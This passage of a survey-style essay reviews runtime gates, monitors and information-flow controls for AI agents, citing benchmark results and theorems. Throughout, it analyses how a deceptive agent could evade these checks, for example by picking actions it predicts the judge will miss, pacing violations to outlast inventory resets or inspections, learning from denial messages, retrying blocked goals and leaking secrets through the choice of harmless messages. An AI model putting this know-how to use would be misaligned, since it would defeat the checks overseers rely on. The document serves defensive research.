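The ledger guarantees a limit on charges, which limits real losses only if the charges are right. They can be wrong if somebody classifies a final payment as refundable or if one event makes many purchases go bad together. Mohammadi's design assigns each action's type outside the agent and charges unrecognised actions at the highest rate that could apply. This removes one opportunity for deception, but the design still relies on the ledger charging each action to the right owner.

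### Harm in the order of steps

No total reveals that an agent read a restricted file before it sent an email. Kaptein and colleagues propose policies on paths, where a path is the sequence of steps an agent has taken in its current task. They write each policy as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1,

where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* its path so far, *s* the action it proposes and Σ a record shared by all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path and the shared record.

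Several of the example policies return a plain yes or no. One blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless the path already contains a person's approval. Another blocks access to personal data unless a classification step came first.

Other policies give a score. Suppose a company grades its data from 0 to 5 and the agent has read a file of grade 3. Every later message to an outsider then scores 3/5, or 0.6. To combine the policies, the gate computes the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

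1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ).

If ten policies each give an action a score of 0.1, the combined score is 0.65, so a gate with many policies may block an action that no single policy would have blocked. Kaptein and colleagues suggest first running new policies without enforcing them to find such cases.

Kaptein and colleagues also assume that agents do not model the gate and plan paths that stay under its thresholds. Without that assumption, they say, the gate catches incidental violations but can't anticipate strategy. This seems too pessimistic for yes-or-no policies, because exact rules hold however well the agent plans, as long as the gate's records are reliable. The problem is more serious for scores, because an agent that knows the threshold can try to keep every action just below it. They suggest that the gate could simulate where a path is heading before allowing the next step,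 but their paper contains no experiments.

Like Schneider's two-state monitor, the sensitivity score penalises harmless messages. Once the agent has read a restricted file, an email about lunch scores as high as one with the file attached. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) try to separate such cases with FORGE, a gate that records which earlier events may have influenced each action. One of its rules denies a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Dependence carries over from step to step, so an email that depends on a summary of the file also depends on the file.

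FORGE has no access to the model's reasoning, so it assumes that everything the model writes depends on the entire conversation the model received. So in a single long conversation, the email about lunch still counts as depending on the restricted file. The record is more informative when several agents work from separate conversations, or when a rule covers only one detail of an action, such as where the recipient's address came from.

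Palumbo and colleagues tested rules of the latter kind on AgentDojo, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, each run five times. Every agent in the table also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model picks the tools that the task needs | 3.1% | 73.4% |
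| Rules on the origin of each action and its details | 0.9% | 62.5% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |

Rules about origin stopped almost as many attacks as the blanket ban in the last row and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. They still prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do. The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, so nobody had designed them with these rules in mind.

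Some rules about the order of steps take far fewer resources to enforce. In a drug-safety system with several agents, Palumbo and colleagues required a supervisor's approval before any agent fetched official drug-label data. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials. With FORGE, no unauthorised request succeeded, and the agents still answered all 15 questions correctly. Another rule let a coding agent publish its changes only if security scans had covered all its edits and had run after the most recent one. A rule that required only that a scan had taken place would miss any edits made after the scan.

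### Testing order rules on recorded attacks

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, asked how well general rules about order would do on attacks that other researchers had already recorded. They wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about which events come before others and by how long. There were five rules, for deletions, disabling of protections, payments, exports of data and changes to devices or settings. Each has the same form:

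for every action *a* of this type, somebody approved *a* earlier.

Kekatos and colleagues ran a standard monitoring program with general rules over logs from AgentDojo and from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which harmless-looking calls lead up to a harmful one. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, about 2% of flagged runs would be attacks. The researchers conclude that the rules could help select runs for human review but are not precise enough to block actions.

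Much of this is due to what the logs lacked. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, and only 6 of the STAC attacks did. Neither collection recorded when events happened or the state of the systems the agent was changing. The approval condition was therefore almost never met, and the rules flagged nearly every action of a risky type. A list of keywords would have given the same results. In AgentDojo the user speaks only once, at the start, so nobody can approve a proposal later. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks where the user keeps talking to the agent, 52.5% of the logs contained permission before a change.

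Better rules were possible where the logs held useful history. For example, an agent might read an inbox, look up past transactions and send money in two different runs, paying a supplier who appears in those transactions in one run and an account number that appears only in an attacker's email in the other. The calls are the same, so a rule can distinguish the runs only by using the history. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags only transfers to payees who are missing from earlier account data. On the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless GPT-4o runs, but the new rule also removed 75 false alarms in a pool of 700 harmless banking runs from many models.

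A rule that relies on history can also fail if an attacker can write to that history. Planted text reversed 94% of the new rule's alarms on the banking tasks. The researchers closed this gap by trusting only payees returned by a lookup the agent had actually made, which neither reduced detection nor added false alarms. They tested this fix only against planted text. An agent working against its overseers chooses its own lookups and may find other ways to shape the history.

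The rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, at that call in another 17.7%, and never in the rest. A gate can block the call in the first two groups. A person reviewing the log would need more warning, but early warnings typically came only one call ahead. These results come from replaying old logs, so they can't show what an agent would have tried after a block.

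### Harm in what the results mean together

An old argument about chatbots applies to the three emails about the customer. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start from the principle that the meaning of a complex text depends on its parts and on how they fit together. They write a forbidden text *w* as

*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ),

where the *e*ᵢ are parts and *S* is the structure that combines them. Every part can be permissible even though *w* is not. If a user obtains each part in a separate conversation, a check on one output has no access to the other parts or to the structure. A user who knows *S* can then put *w* together, so a system that checks outputs one at a time can't guarantee that nobody will obtain *w*.

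The decomposition argument is valid, but its practical importance depends on its premises. Any forbidden text can be split into permitted parts, since the parts can be as small as single letters. But a user who can assemble a text from letters already has the text and gains nothing. Decomposition is useful only if the parts are large enough to save work and still innocent enough to pass. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and say that the practical risk must be judged case by case. In an experiment reported in *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), spreading a task over separate sessions made some models, but not others, more likely to complete something harmful.

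The premise that somebody knows the structure is easier to satisfy with an agent than with a human user. A human may need the model's help because they don't know how the parts fit together, whereas an agent that planned the task already knows. But an agent has to produce an effect in the world, and if it assembles the result itself and sends it as one message, a judge can examine the whole message. The parts stay separate only if the agent sends them out through separate actions and an outside person or program combines them, as the contractor might with the three emails.

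The remaining premise is that the check can't connect the parts. This was realistic for a public chatbot in 2023, but it is not necessarily true of a gate that keeps a log. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse checks that pool several inputs and outputs. They expected composition to remain a problem for such checks, although one of their stricter impossibility results would no longer apply.

Remembering past actions is enough to control payments, because a gate can add up transfers without understanding them, but no formula determines what three emails reveal together. When the steps of a plan are programs, Glukhov and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given non-trivial property. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but the long struggle to detect malicious software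 suggests that the practical problem is hard too. A gate therefore needs a judge that can interpret the log, and that judge will miss some harmful plans.

### The harm window

A judge that reads a growing log has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured this with about 6,200 artificial agent transcripts. Some contain decomposition, in which a user leads the agent to a harmful goal through innocent-looking requests. Some contain planted instructions, and many others are harmless. In each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing anything harmful and closes with the tool call that achieves the goal.

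In one transcript, the window in which a monitor has grounds to raise the alarm and can still do so in time runs from message 25 to message 68. The typical window was 10 messages long for decomposition and only 2 for planted instructions.

The table gives results for decomposition with one open model, Gemma 4, as the monitor. The monitors could flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The two columns may use different thresholds, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each measure.

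| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message; judges the action | 78% | 33% |
| Everything so far; judges what the tasks amount to together | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far; judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that another step has picked out as relevant | 93% | 50% |

Reading the history raised detection from 78% to well over 90%, which supports the case for memory. The monitors were much worse at timing, almost entirely because they raised the alarm too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm by themselves. For a gate, this failure is milder than the last column suggests, because an early block still prevents the harm and the limit on false alarms already restricts how often the monitor can stop harmless work. But an early flag gives a human reviewer little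 evidence, and the monitor may be reacting to how a request sounds rather than to what the agent does.

Pramod and colleagues tested this with altered transcripts in which the agent refuses just when the harm would have begun. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts. The monitors were partly reacting to the user's request.

The benchmark's results are hard to apply to deceptive agents. In the benchmark, the harmful goal comes from a user's messages or a planted instruction, so it leaves traces that a monitor can read. An agent with a hidden goal of its own may never write it down, and its user's requests will be innocent. Pramod and colleagues say that good results on their benchmark don't show robustness against an intentional adversary. They also cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) that comes closer to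 this situation. An agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that received more history missed it, but one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

The timing measurements are rough. One model wrote every agent message and tool result in the transcripts, and other models marked where the harm began. When two models marked the same 40 transcripts, they chose the same message in about two-thirds of them.

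### Keeping an inventory across sessions

Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, looks for misuse that no single conversation reveals. Experts first list the components that each kind of harmful project requires. After every session, a model reads what the assistant produced and marks which components appeared. Magnet then merges the lists for each user:

inventory = components from session 1 ∪ components from session 2 ∪ …

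Magnet raises an alarm when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for any one project. Harmless sessions and repeats add nothing to the inventory. Magnet also ignores the reasons users give for their requests, because a user can easily invent an innocent one.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 test cases. Magnet's precision in the table is calculated from its recall and its published F1 score of 84.0%, which combines precision and recall.

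| Detector | Precision (share of alarms that were right) | Recall (share of misuse caught) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Magnet | about 95% | 75.0% |

The detector that judged sessions separately was almost always right when it raised an alarm, but it missed more than half of the misuse. Looking across sessions caught about half of what it missed, and Magnet's method added only three points to that. Magnet's method may matter more when someone tries to hide the evidence. With heavy repetition in the history, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the detector that kept 20 messages and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. But the 20-message detector did better at one intermediate level of repetition, so Magnet's advantage is uncertain.

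Magnet still missed a quarter of the misuse, even though the attackers did not try to adapt to it. It also recognises only projects that an expert has already broken down into components, and Isak and Dressman tested two such projects. This limitation is serious against a deceptive agent, because a company can list the components of a known type of fraud but may not anticipate the agent's plan.

### One operator's log or many accounts

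A person can try to hide a project from an AI company by dividing it among several accounts or companies, so that no company can reconstruct the whole. Magnet would fail here because it links sessions by user account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking sessions by payment details, devices or network addresses, which are harder to multiply than accounts. They have not tested this, and it would not connect the records of different companies.

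An agent deployed inside one company is in a weaker position. The operator issues its credentials, supplies its tools and can log every call it makes. To get another account, the agent has to take an action that the gate can also check. So Glukhov and colleagues' premise that nobody can connect the parts is false here, at least for parts that pass through the company's own systems.

This advantage exists only if the gate's memory is as broad as the operator's log, and many gates remember much less.

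| What the memory covers | What it can connect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One session | The steps of one task | The same agent's next session |
| One agent | All of that agent's sessions | Steps that it hands to other agents |
| The whole deployment | Every agent and session in the company | Steps in other companies' systems, and what recipients combine |

AWS's call limits belong in the first row, since a new session resets them. The fifty purchasing agents illustrate the failure in the second row, because each stayed within its own limits. Enforcement is harder when one agent delegates part of a task to another. Kaptein and colleagues would at least pass the highest sensitivity of the data that the second agent read back to the first, but they regard the rest of the problem as unsolved. Some violations arise only from what two agents know together, so they won't appear in either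 agent's record alone.

Even a company-wide record may lag behind events. Kaptein and colleagues use a product from the company Kyvvu as their reference system, and it updates its shared record with a short delay. They acknowledge that the system may therefore miss violations when many agents act at the same time, as in Peng's example of the two transfers.

The operator also has to decide how long the memory should last. Mohammadi recommends short periods to limit sudden bursts and longer ones to limit slow campaigns. This is simple for money, because a monthly total can run alongside a daily one. It is harder for an inventory like Magnet's, which never removes a component. An honest agent that does varied work for years could gradually collect enough components to set off an alarm. If the operator clears the inventory every month to prevent this, an agent can avoid the alarm by waiting a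 month between steps.

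## An agent that can predict its checker

An agent can wait a month between steps only if it knows that the operator clears the inventory every month. It might read this in a product's documentation or infer it from earlier denials. Developers disclose a lot about their gates. Anthropic has described what its classifier receives and blocks, and Codex gives a denied agent the reviewer's reason. Even without this information, the agent may be able to guess how a judge will assess a command, because most judges are language models too.

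None of this weakens an exact rule, since Ray's theorem on exact enforcement holds even for an agent that has read the gate's code. But a judge's miss rate depends on which violations the judge receives.

### What happens to a judge's miss rate

Suppose a judge misses 2% of violations, and an agent can think of many ways to reach a forbidden result. Before proposing one, the agent predicts whether the judge will miss it, and it drops every idea that it expects the judge to catch. Let *b* be the judge's ordinary miss rate. Let *s* be the share of the judge's misses that the agent predicts correctly, and *f* the share of its catches that the agent mistakes for misses. Among the violations that the agent actually proposes, the miss rate is

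*sb* ÷ (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *s* at 90% and *f* at 10%, the miss rate rises from 2% to about 16%. If the agent mistakes only 1% of catches for misses, the miss rate rises to 65%. The judge hasn't changed, and its miss rate is still 2% for violations that nobody selected. In the second case, the agent drops about 35 ideas for each one it proposes, but the gate has no record of them because the agent never turned them into tool calls.

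This selection effect also makes test results hard to interpret. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that the miss rate of a monitor OpenAI had once used in production ranged from 0.5% to 23% depending on how the evaluators produced the violations, even with the same deployment and tasks. A developer who quotes a miss rate therefore also needs to argue that the test violations resemble those a deployed agent would choose, or are harder to catch. Griffin and colleagues consider it an open problem to make this argument convincing.

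*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports UK AISI tests indicating that many of the properties that let monitors catch frontier models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

### Calibrating for an adversary

A developer who expects an adversary can make the judge stricter in advance. Against an opponent who tampers with what the judge reads, Ray's bound on the risk for a task of *H* actions is δ + *H* × η, where δ is the risk that the developer accepts and η is the most that tampering can add to the miss rate. To bring the risk back down to δ, the developer calibrates the judge to a miss rate per action of

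δ/*H* − η

instead of δ/*H*. Tampering can then raise the miss rate to δ/*H* at most, and the whole task carries a risk of at most δ. The method works only if the developer has verified that η is smaller than δ/*H*.

For a risk of 0.1 over 20 actions, δ/*H* is 0.005, so tampering must add less than half a percentage point to the miss rate. The table shows what different values of η would require. The second-to-last column uses the conformal calibration rule, and the last column uses the simulated judge whose scores follow two bell curves.

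| Most that tampering can add (η) | Miss rate to calibrate to | Recorded violations needed, at least | Lowest possible false-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 199 | 53% |
| 0.2 percentage points | 0.3% | 333 | 60% |
| 0.4 percentage points | 0.1% | 999 | 72% |
| 0.5 percentage points or more | None | No number is enough | 100% |

The rises that Ray measured for 8 of 11 judges are at least forty times the limit in this example.

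A small measured rise wouldn't be enough either, because the guarantee needs an upper limit on η that holds at every threshold. An experiment gives only a lower limit, since somebody could always find a more effective way to tamper. Even for one known kind of tampering, a developer would need to test about 600 altered violations without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.5%.

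Against some adversaries, no threshold is useful. If tampering can give violations the full range of scores that acceptable actions receive, a gate that relies on the score must block everything to catch every violation. Ray proves this for the case where altered violations sometimes score in every range where acceptable actions sometimes score.

An agent that chooses its own actions might be able to raise the miss rate through the same kind of selection. In the first example of selection, the miss rate rose by about 14 percentage points without any change to the judge's input. If η had to cover that rise as well, it would be far above the limit of half a percentage point. The developer would also find η harder to verify, because the agent can vary the action, its timing and its wording.

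### What a block tells the agent

A gate also changes what the agent proposes next. In the airline tests this was useful, because an agent that received the reason for a block could look for a permitted solution. But a deceptive agent can use the same message to learn what the judge noticed. The operator can safely give a full explanation when an exact rule blocks an action, but when a judge does, the explanation that most helps an honest agent may also most help a deceptive one.

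Repeated attempts improve an agent's odds even if the agent learns nothing from them. If a judge has an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is 43% after three attempts and 98% after twenty. A limit on denials, such as the one in auto mode, is therefore part of the protection. Real attempts aren't independent, though. A judge that recognises the goal may block every version of it, and an agent that learns from each denial may succeed more often than these figures indicate.

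Ray proves that a developer can't work out the effects of a gate from logs recorded without one. The proof compares two systems, each with two steps. Suppose, for example, that agents A and B both begin with a proposal that is a violation 20% of the time. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so the scores carry no information. If nothing blocks the first proposal, the second is always harmless, and the two agents' logs look alike.

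The agents differ only after a block, when agent A proposes something harmless and agent B makes a new proposal that is a violation half the time. A gate that must never let a violation through has to block the first proposal from either agent. It can allow agent A's second proposal, so it blocks an average of 0.8 acceptable actions per task, but it has to block agent B's second proposal too, which raises the average to 1.3. If the developer assumes that B is like A and allows the second proposal, half of B's tasks end in a violation. The developer cannot determine from the logs and scores which agent is behind the gate.

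A second model of Ray's, also with invented numbers, shows how wrong a forecast from logs can be. The judge gives a high score to 40% of first proposals, and 80% of those are violations. It gives a low score to the other 60%, of which 20% are violations. Without a gate, 44% of tasks end in a violation. A developer who replays the logs would expect a gate that blocks high scores to leave only the low-scoring violations, which occur in

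0.6 × 0.2 = 12%

of tasks. But a blocked agent tries again. Its second proposal always gets a low score, yet after a blocked high-scoring proposal it is a violation 60% of the time. These retries add 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, so the true figure is 36%. The gate prevents far less than the logs suggest.

A gate can block fewer acceptable actions at the same risk if it remembers what it has blocked, because a low score means something different after a high-scoring attempt. With the risk held at 5% in this model, the best gate with a full memory blocks 0.55 acceptable actions per task. The best gate that uses only the current score and step number blocks 0.86, and a gate with a fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

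Ray's experiments also show feedback in a real agent. In the runs of 949 tasks with planted instructions, fewer attacks succeeded with either gate than without one, but such totals can hide attacks that succeed only with a gate. In a separate set of 389 tasks, Ray compared each gated run with an ungated run of the same task.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded only without the gate | Attacks that succeeded only with the gate |
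|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 | 5 |
| Lighter | 29 | 22 |

The lighter gate's advantage of seven attacks could easily be due to chance. Some of the attacks in the last column could reflect ordinary variation between runs, if the agent doesn't always repeat itself exactly, though Ray takes them as proof that blocking changes what the agent does. The agent was following planted instructions, not studying the gate, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a deceptive agent could learn from being blocked.

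Developers can measure feedback by rerunning tasks with the gate in place, and Ray wants them to report these reruns and whether the agent can tell that something blocked it. Reruns are much better evidence than replayed logs, but they only show how the tested agent behaved during the rerun. An agent that recognises the rerun as a test may accept every block, even if it would try to get around them in deployment.

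### Inspecting at random

An operator can make a check harder to predict by randomizing part of it. For instance, an expert could review a random sample of actions in depth before they take effect, as well as those the judge flags. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The operator can even announce the odds, since an agent that knows them still can't tell whether its next action will be in the sample.

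The theory of inspection games studies such checks. Researchers have applied it to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion, where an inspector can't check everything and the other side knows it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from data protection in which an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. The chance of finding a particular fault is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32%, in one audit. Over three audits it is

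1 − (1 − 0.32)³ = 69%.

Applied to an agent, the same formula shows that random inspection works much better against repeated violations than against a single one. If experts review 1% of actions and recognise 80% of the violations among them, they catch a single violation 0.8% of the time. The chance of catching at least one violation rises to 55% over 100 violations and 91% over 300. Random inspection therefore complements a running total, because a plan that spreads its harm over many forbidden steps gives reviewers many chances to catch it, but it offers little protection against one disastrous transfer.

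The selection effect applies to human reviewers too. Random review stops the agent from predicting when someone will look, but not from predicting what they will recognise. If the agent chooses violations that experts recognise only 5% of the time, the chance of catching at least one out of 100 falls from 55% to about 5%.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who must spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of periods. The other side can count the inspections and can violate more than once, for example by stealing nuclear material in small amounts. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation. The best probability of inspecting in a given period depends on how many periods and inspections remain and on the size of the penalty. It doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which helps because the inspector usually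 doesn't know.

If the inspector commits to these odds in advance, the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain and violates them once the inspections run out. Take an agent that wants to commit one violation within ten days, while the operator has two inspections that are certain to detect it. Let a successful violation be worth 1 to the agent and getting caught cost it *b*, where *b* is now the penalty. By von Stengel's formula, the agent's expected gain is

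36 ÷ (45 + 10*b* + *b*²).

If getting caught ends the game but carries no further penalty, *b* is zero and the gain is 0.8. The agent waits until the operator has used both inspections, and it succeeds unless one of them falls on the last day, a 2 in 10 chance. If the penalty is five times the value of success, the operator does better by saving inspections for later, and the agent's chance of success falls to 30%.

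A small stock of inspections may therefore only delay the violation. Operators of AI agents can avoid this by inspecting each action with the same probability indefinitely. They can also read logs without the agent's knowledge, whereas factory staff notice when an inspector arrives.

### Whether an agent has anything to lose

The penalty makes a large difference in this game, but it is unclear what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the economics of crime to language models. A model produces answers, and a second model, the auditor, decides which of them to check. The first model has an incentive to behave well if

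*p* × (*R* − *P*) > Ω,

where *p* is the probability of an audit, *R* the reward for good behavior, *P* the reward after a detected failure (usually negative), and Ω the benefit of misbehaving. If *R* − *P* is 10 and Ω is 1, the auditor has to check more than 10% of answers.

The penalty here is a change to the model's weights during training. Agarwal and colleagues call a behavior "incentivized" only if training makes it more likely, and they don't assume that the model thinks about rewards. Their condition also applies to each prompt separately, so if audits are rare for some kinds of task, the penalty may do little to discourage misconduct on those tasks, even when the average audit rate is high.

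In their model, the auditor also responds to rewards and checks less when it rarely finds anything. When neither side can gain by changing its behavior, the audit rate is Ω ÷ (*R* − *P*). Doubling the gap between reward and punishment therefore halves the audit rate but leaves the rate of good behavior unchanged, because that depends only on the auditor's own incentives. An operator could avoid this by committing to an inspection rate, as in von Stengel's game. Agarwal and colleagues instead adjust the rewards during training. In a small coding system, this reduced hallucinations by as much as 52%, but the experiment tested unreliable answers, not strategic deception.

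A deployed agent is in a different position, because its weights usually stay fixed while it works. An operator who catches it can end its task or withdraw its credentials, and the developer can retrain or replace the model. Whether any of these deters the agent depends on its goal. An agent with a long-term plan may wait, because it could lose many later opportunities if caught. An agent that needs only one success, or that expects the developer to replace it soon anyway, may have nothing to lose. A reckless agent may not consider getting caught at all.

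The theory doesn't show which of these cases describes current models, so an operator has little basis for relying on deterrence. Detection is useful even when it doesn't deter the agent, because an operator who finds a violation can stop the agent and every other copy of the same model.

### Judges that are weaker than the agent

Operators usually want a judge that is faster and cheaper than the agent it checks. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a group that includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, proved that this gap can make reliable filtering impossible. Their main theorem concerns filters that read a prompt before a model does:

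If time-lock puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

A time-lock puzzle is a message that is quick to seal but takes a set amount of computing time to open. A design from 1996 requires the solver to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes can take a shortcut, but cryptographers assume that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. In the theorem, a harmful instruction is inside such a puzzle. The model has enough computing time to open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't have enough even to detect the instruction.

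A second theorem is more relevant to a gate, because a gate checks a model's outputs. It shows that for every model there is another, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs longer than the model. However, Ball and colleagues construct the standard of harm for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular harm people care about is undetectable.

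Both theorems assert that such models exist, which rules out a general proof that a fast and clever enough filter will work for every model. Ball and colleagues accept that the models they construct behave in contrived ways, and the theorems don't show that today's agents hide anything like this from today's judges. The first theorem wouldn't apply if the judge had as much computing power as the agent, but the operator would then need a reason to trust that judge more than the agent.

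Both of these theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A fast method for factoring large numbers would break the 1996 puzzle, but the theorems need only some secure time-lock puzzle to exist. In two other versions of the prompt theorem, the model cooperates with the harmful user. One assumes only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and the other assumes public-key encryption. New results in cryptography, including those of 2026, therefore undermine the theorems only if they rule out these tools entirely, not just one way of building them. Undermining the theorems wouldn't make judges reliable, since the misses researchers have measured don't depend on cryptography.

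The daily cap is outside the model and holds against any agent, so Ball and colleagues' conclusion that no filter outside a model can make it safe is too strong for gates. The theorem about prompts also applies only when innocent prompts are varied, which makes a harmful one easier to disguise. A transfer tool that accepts only a recipient from a fixed list and a whole number of dollars leaves very little room to disguise a harmful request, unlike an email tool that accepts any text.

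## Leaks, hidden messages and cooperation between agents

An email tool that accepts any text also lets an agent pass on a secret. In the example of the three emails about a customer's job, town and operation, the agent did this in plain words, so a judge that read all three could detect the leak. An agent can also reveal a secret without writing any of it, by choosing which of several harmless messages to send based on the secret.

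### Why one trace can't show a leak

Suppose a contractor asks the email-and-payments assistant when a customer is free for a call, and the assistant reads the customer's file and answers "Thursday". If it would have given that answer whatever the file contained, the contractor has learned nothing about the file. But if it answers "Thursday" for customers with a serious illness and "Friday" for everyone else, a contractor who knows this has learned that the customer is ill. The two cases produce the same trace and differ in what the assistant would have replied if the file had been different.

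Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave the standard definition of a system without such leaks in 1982. Their definition, which *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) expresses in formal logic, concerns a system that several people share. One group of users does not interfere with another if the second group would see the same outputs even without the first group's commands. For secret data, the equivalent condition is called noninterference:

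if two runs have the same public inputs, they also have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so for an agent, the definition of noninterference compares the probabilities of outputs. With or without probabilities, disproving noninterference requires two traces, as *Hypercontracts* (2021) explains for ordinary programs. A monitor observes only one trace, so by Schneider's theorem it cannot enforce such policies.

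A gate must therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing to the contractor that the file could have influenced". This rule stops the assistant that would reveal the illness, but it also stops the one that says "Thursday" to everybody.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example where a monitor has to stop a run because of what would happen in a different run. A program tells a model to remember that *x* is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to change *x* to true. In either case, it then asks for *x*. When the secret is true, the monitor could mark the conversation as secret and withhold the answer. But when the secret is false, the program skips the middle step, so the monitor has nothing to mark and the public answer reveals the secret. The paper's monitor therefore stops the program whenever a secret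 causes it to write to a public conversation, even though nothing has leaked yet.

Stopping a system can itself leak information. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) gives this as a reason why shutting a system down can't guarantee privacy. If a gate blocks only the replies about customers who are ill, the contractor can infer from a missing reply that the customer is ill.

Secure multi-execution, an older technique that *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) mentions, runs the program several times at different levels of secrecy. For the assistant, this could mean that a copy without access to the file writes every message to the contractor. That copy can't reveal the file's contents even if it tries, but it also can't use them to write a better reply, and the operator has to pay for two agents.

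### Labels on data

Most systems for agents instead use information-flow control, which labels data by secrecy and source and restricts where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built an early system of this kind, FIDES, at Microsoft. A secrecy label in FIDES can list the people allowed to read the data. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

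readers of the summary = readers of file 1 ∩ readers of file 2.

A second label records whether the data came from a trusted source. A summary is trusted only if everything in it is.

FIDES checks these labels before a tool call runs. It allows a consequential call only if the call and all its arguments are labelled trusted. It allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. This recipient check doesn't stop planted instructions from steering the agent, but it limits the damage they can do.

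The check on recipients is more useful against a deceptive agent than the check on consequential calls, because it doesn't depend on the agent's motives. Costa and colleagues count the model itself as trusted, so a model with a goal of its own passes the check on consequential calls as long as it has read only trusted data.

Like FORGE, FIDES treats everything a model writes as dependent on the whole conversation, so reading one confidential file would restrict the agent for the rest of its task. To avoid this, FIDES can store the file in a variable and give the model only the variable's name. The model can then, for example, forward three emails without reading them. If it needs to know something about their contents, an isolated model with no tools reads them and answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The label also records that form, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer while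 refusing free text.

On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were on. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks than a simpler agent under the same kind of checks, and with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, 16% more.

FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. It stops an agent from copying secret data into a public message, but an observer may still learn something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues accepted this weaker guarantee because enforcing noninterference would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret. The compromise is sensible against most planted instructions but less reassuring against a deceptive agent, which could choose its calls to send a signal.

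CaMeL, another system from 2025, divides the work between two models. One turns the user's request into a program and never reads the data the program will handle. The other reads the data and returns values but can't call tools. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes this as separating control flow from data flow. Each value also carries what CaMeL calls capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy on these capabilities. For example, a payment tool might require that the recipient come from a trusted source.

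These policies can be more precise than a ranking of secrecy levels. But *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) points out that the guarantee then depends on each tool's policy being correct. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking, including one in how it labels steps that a program skips.

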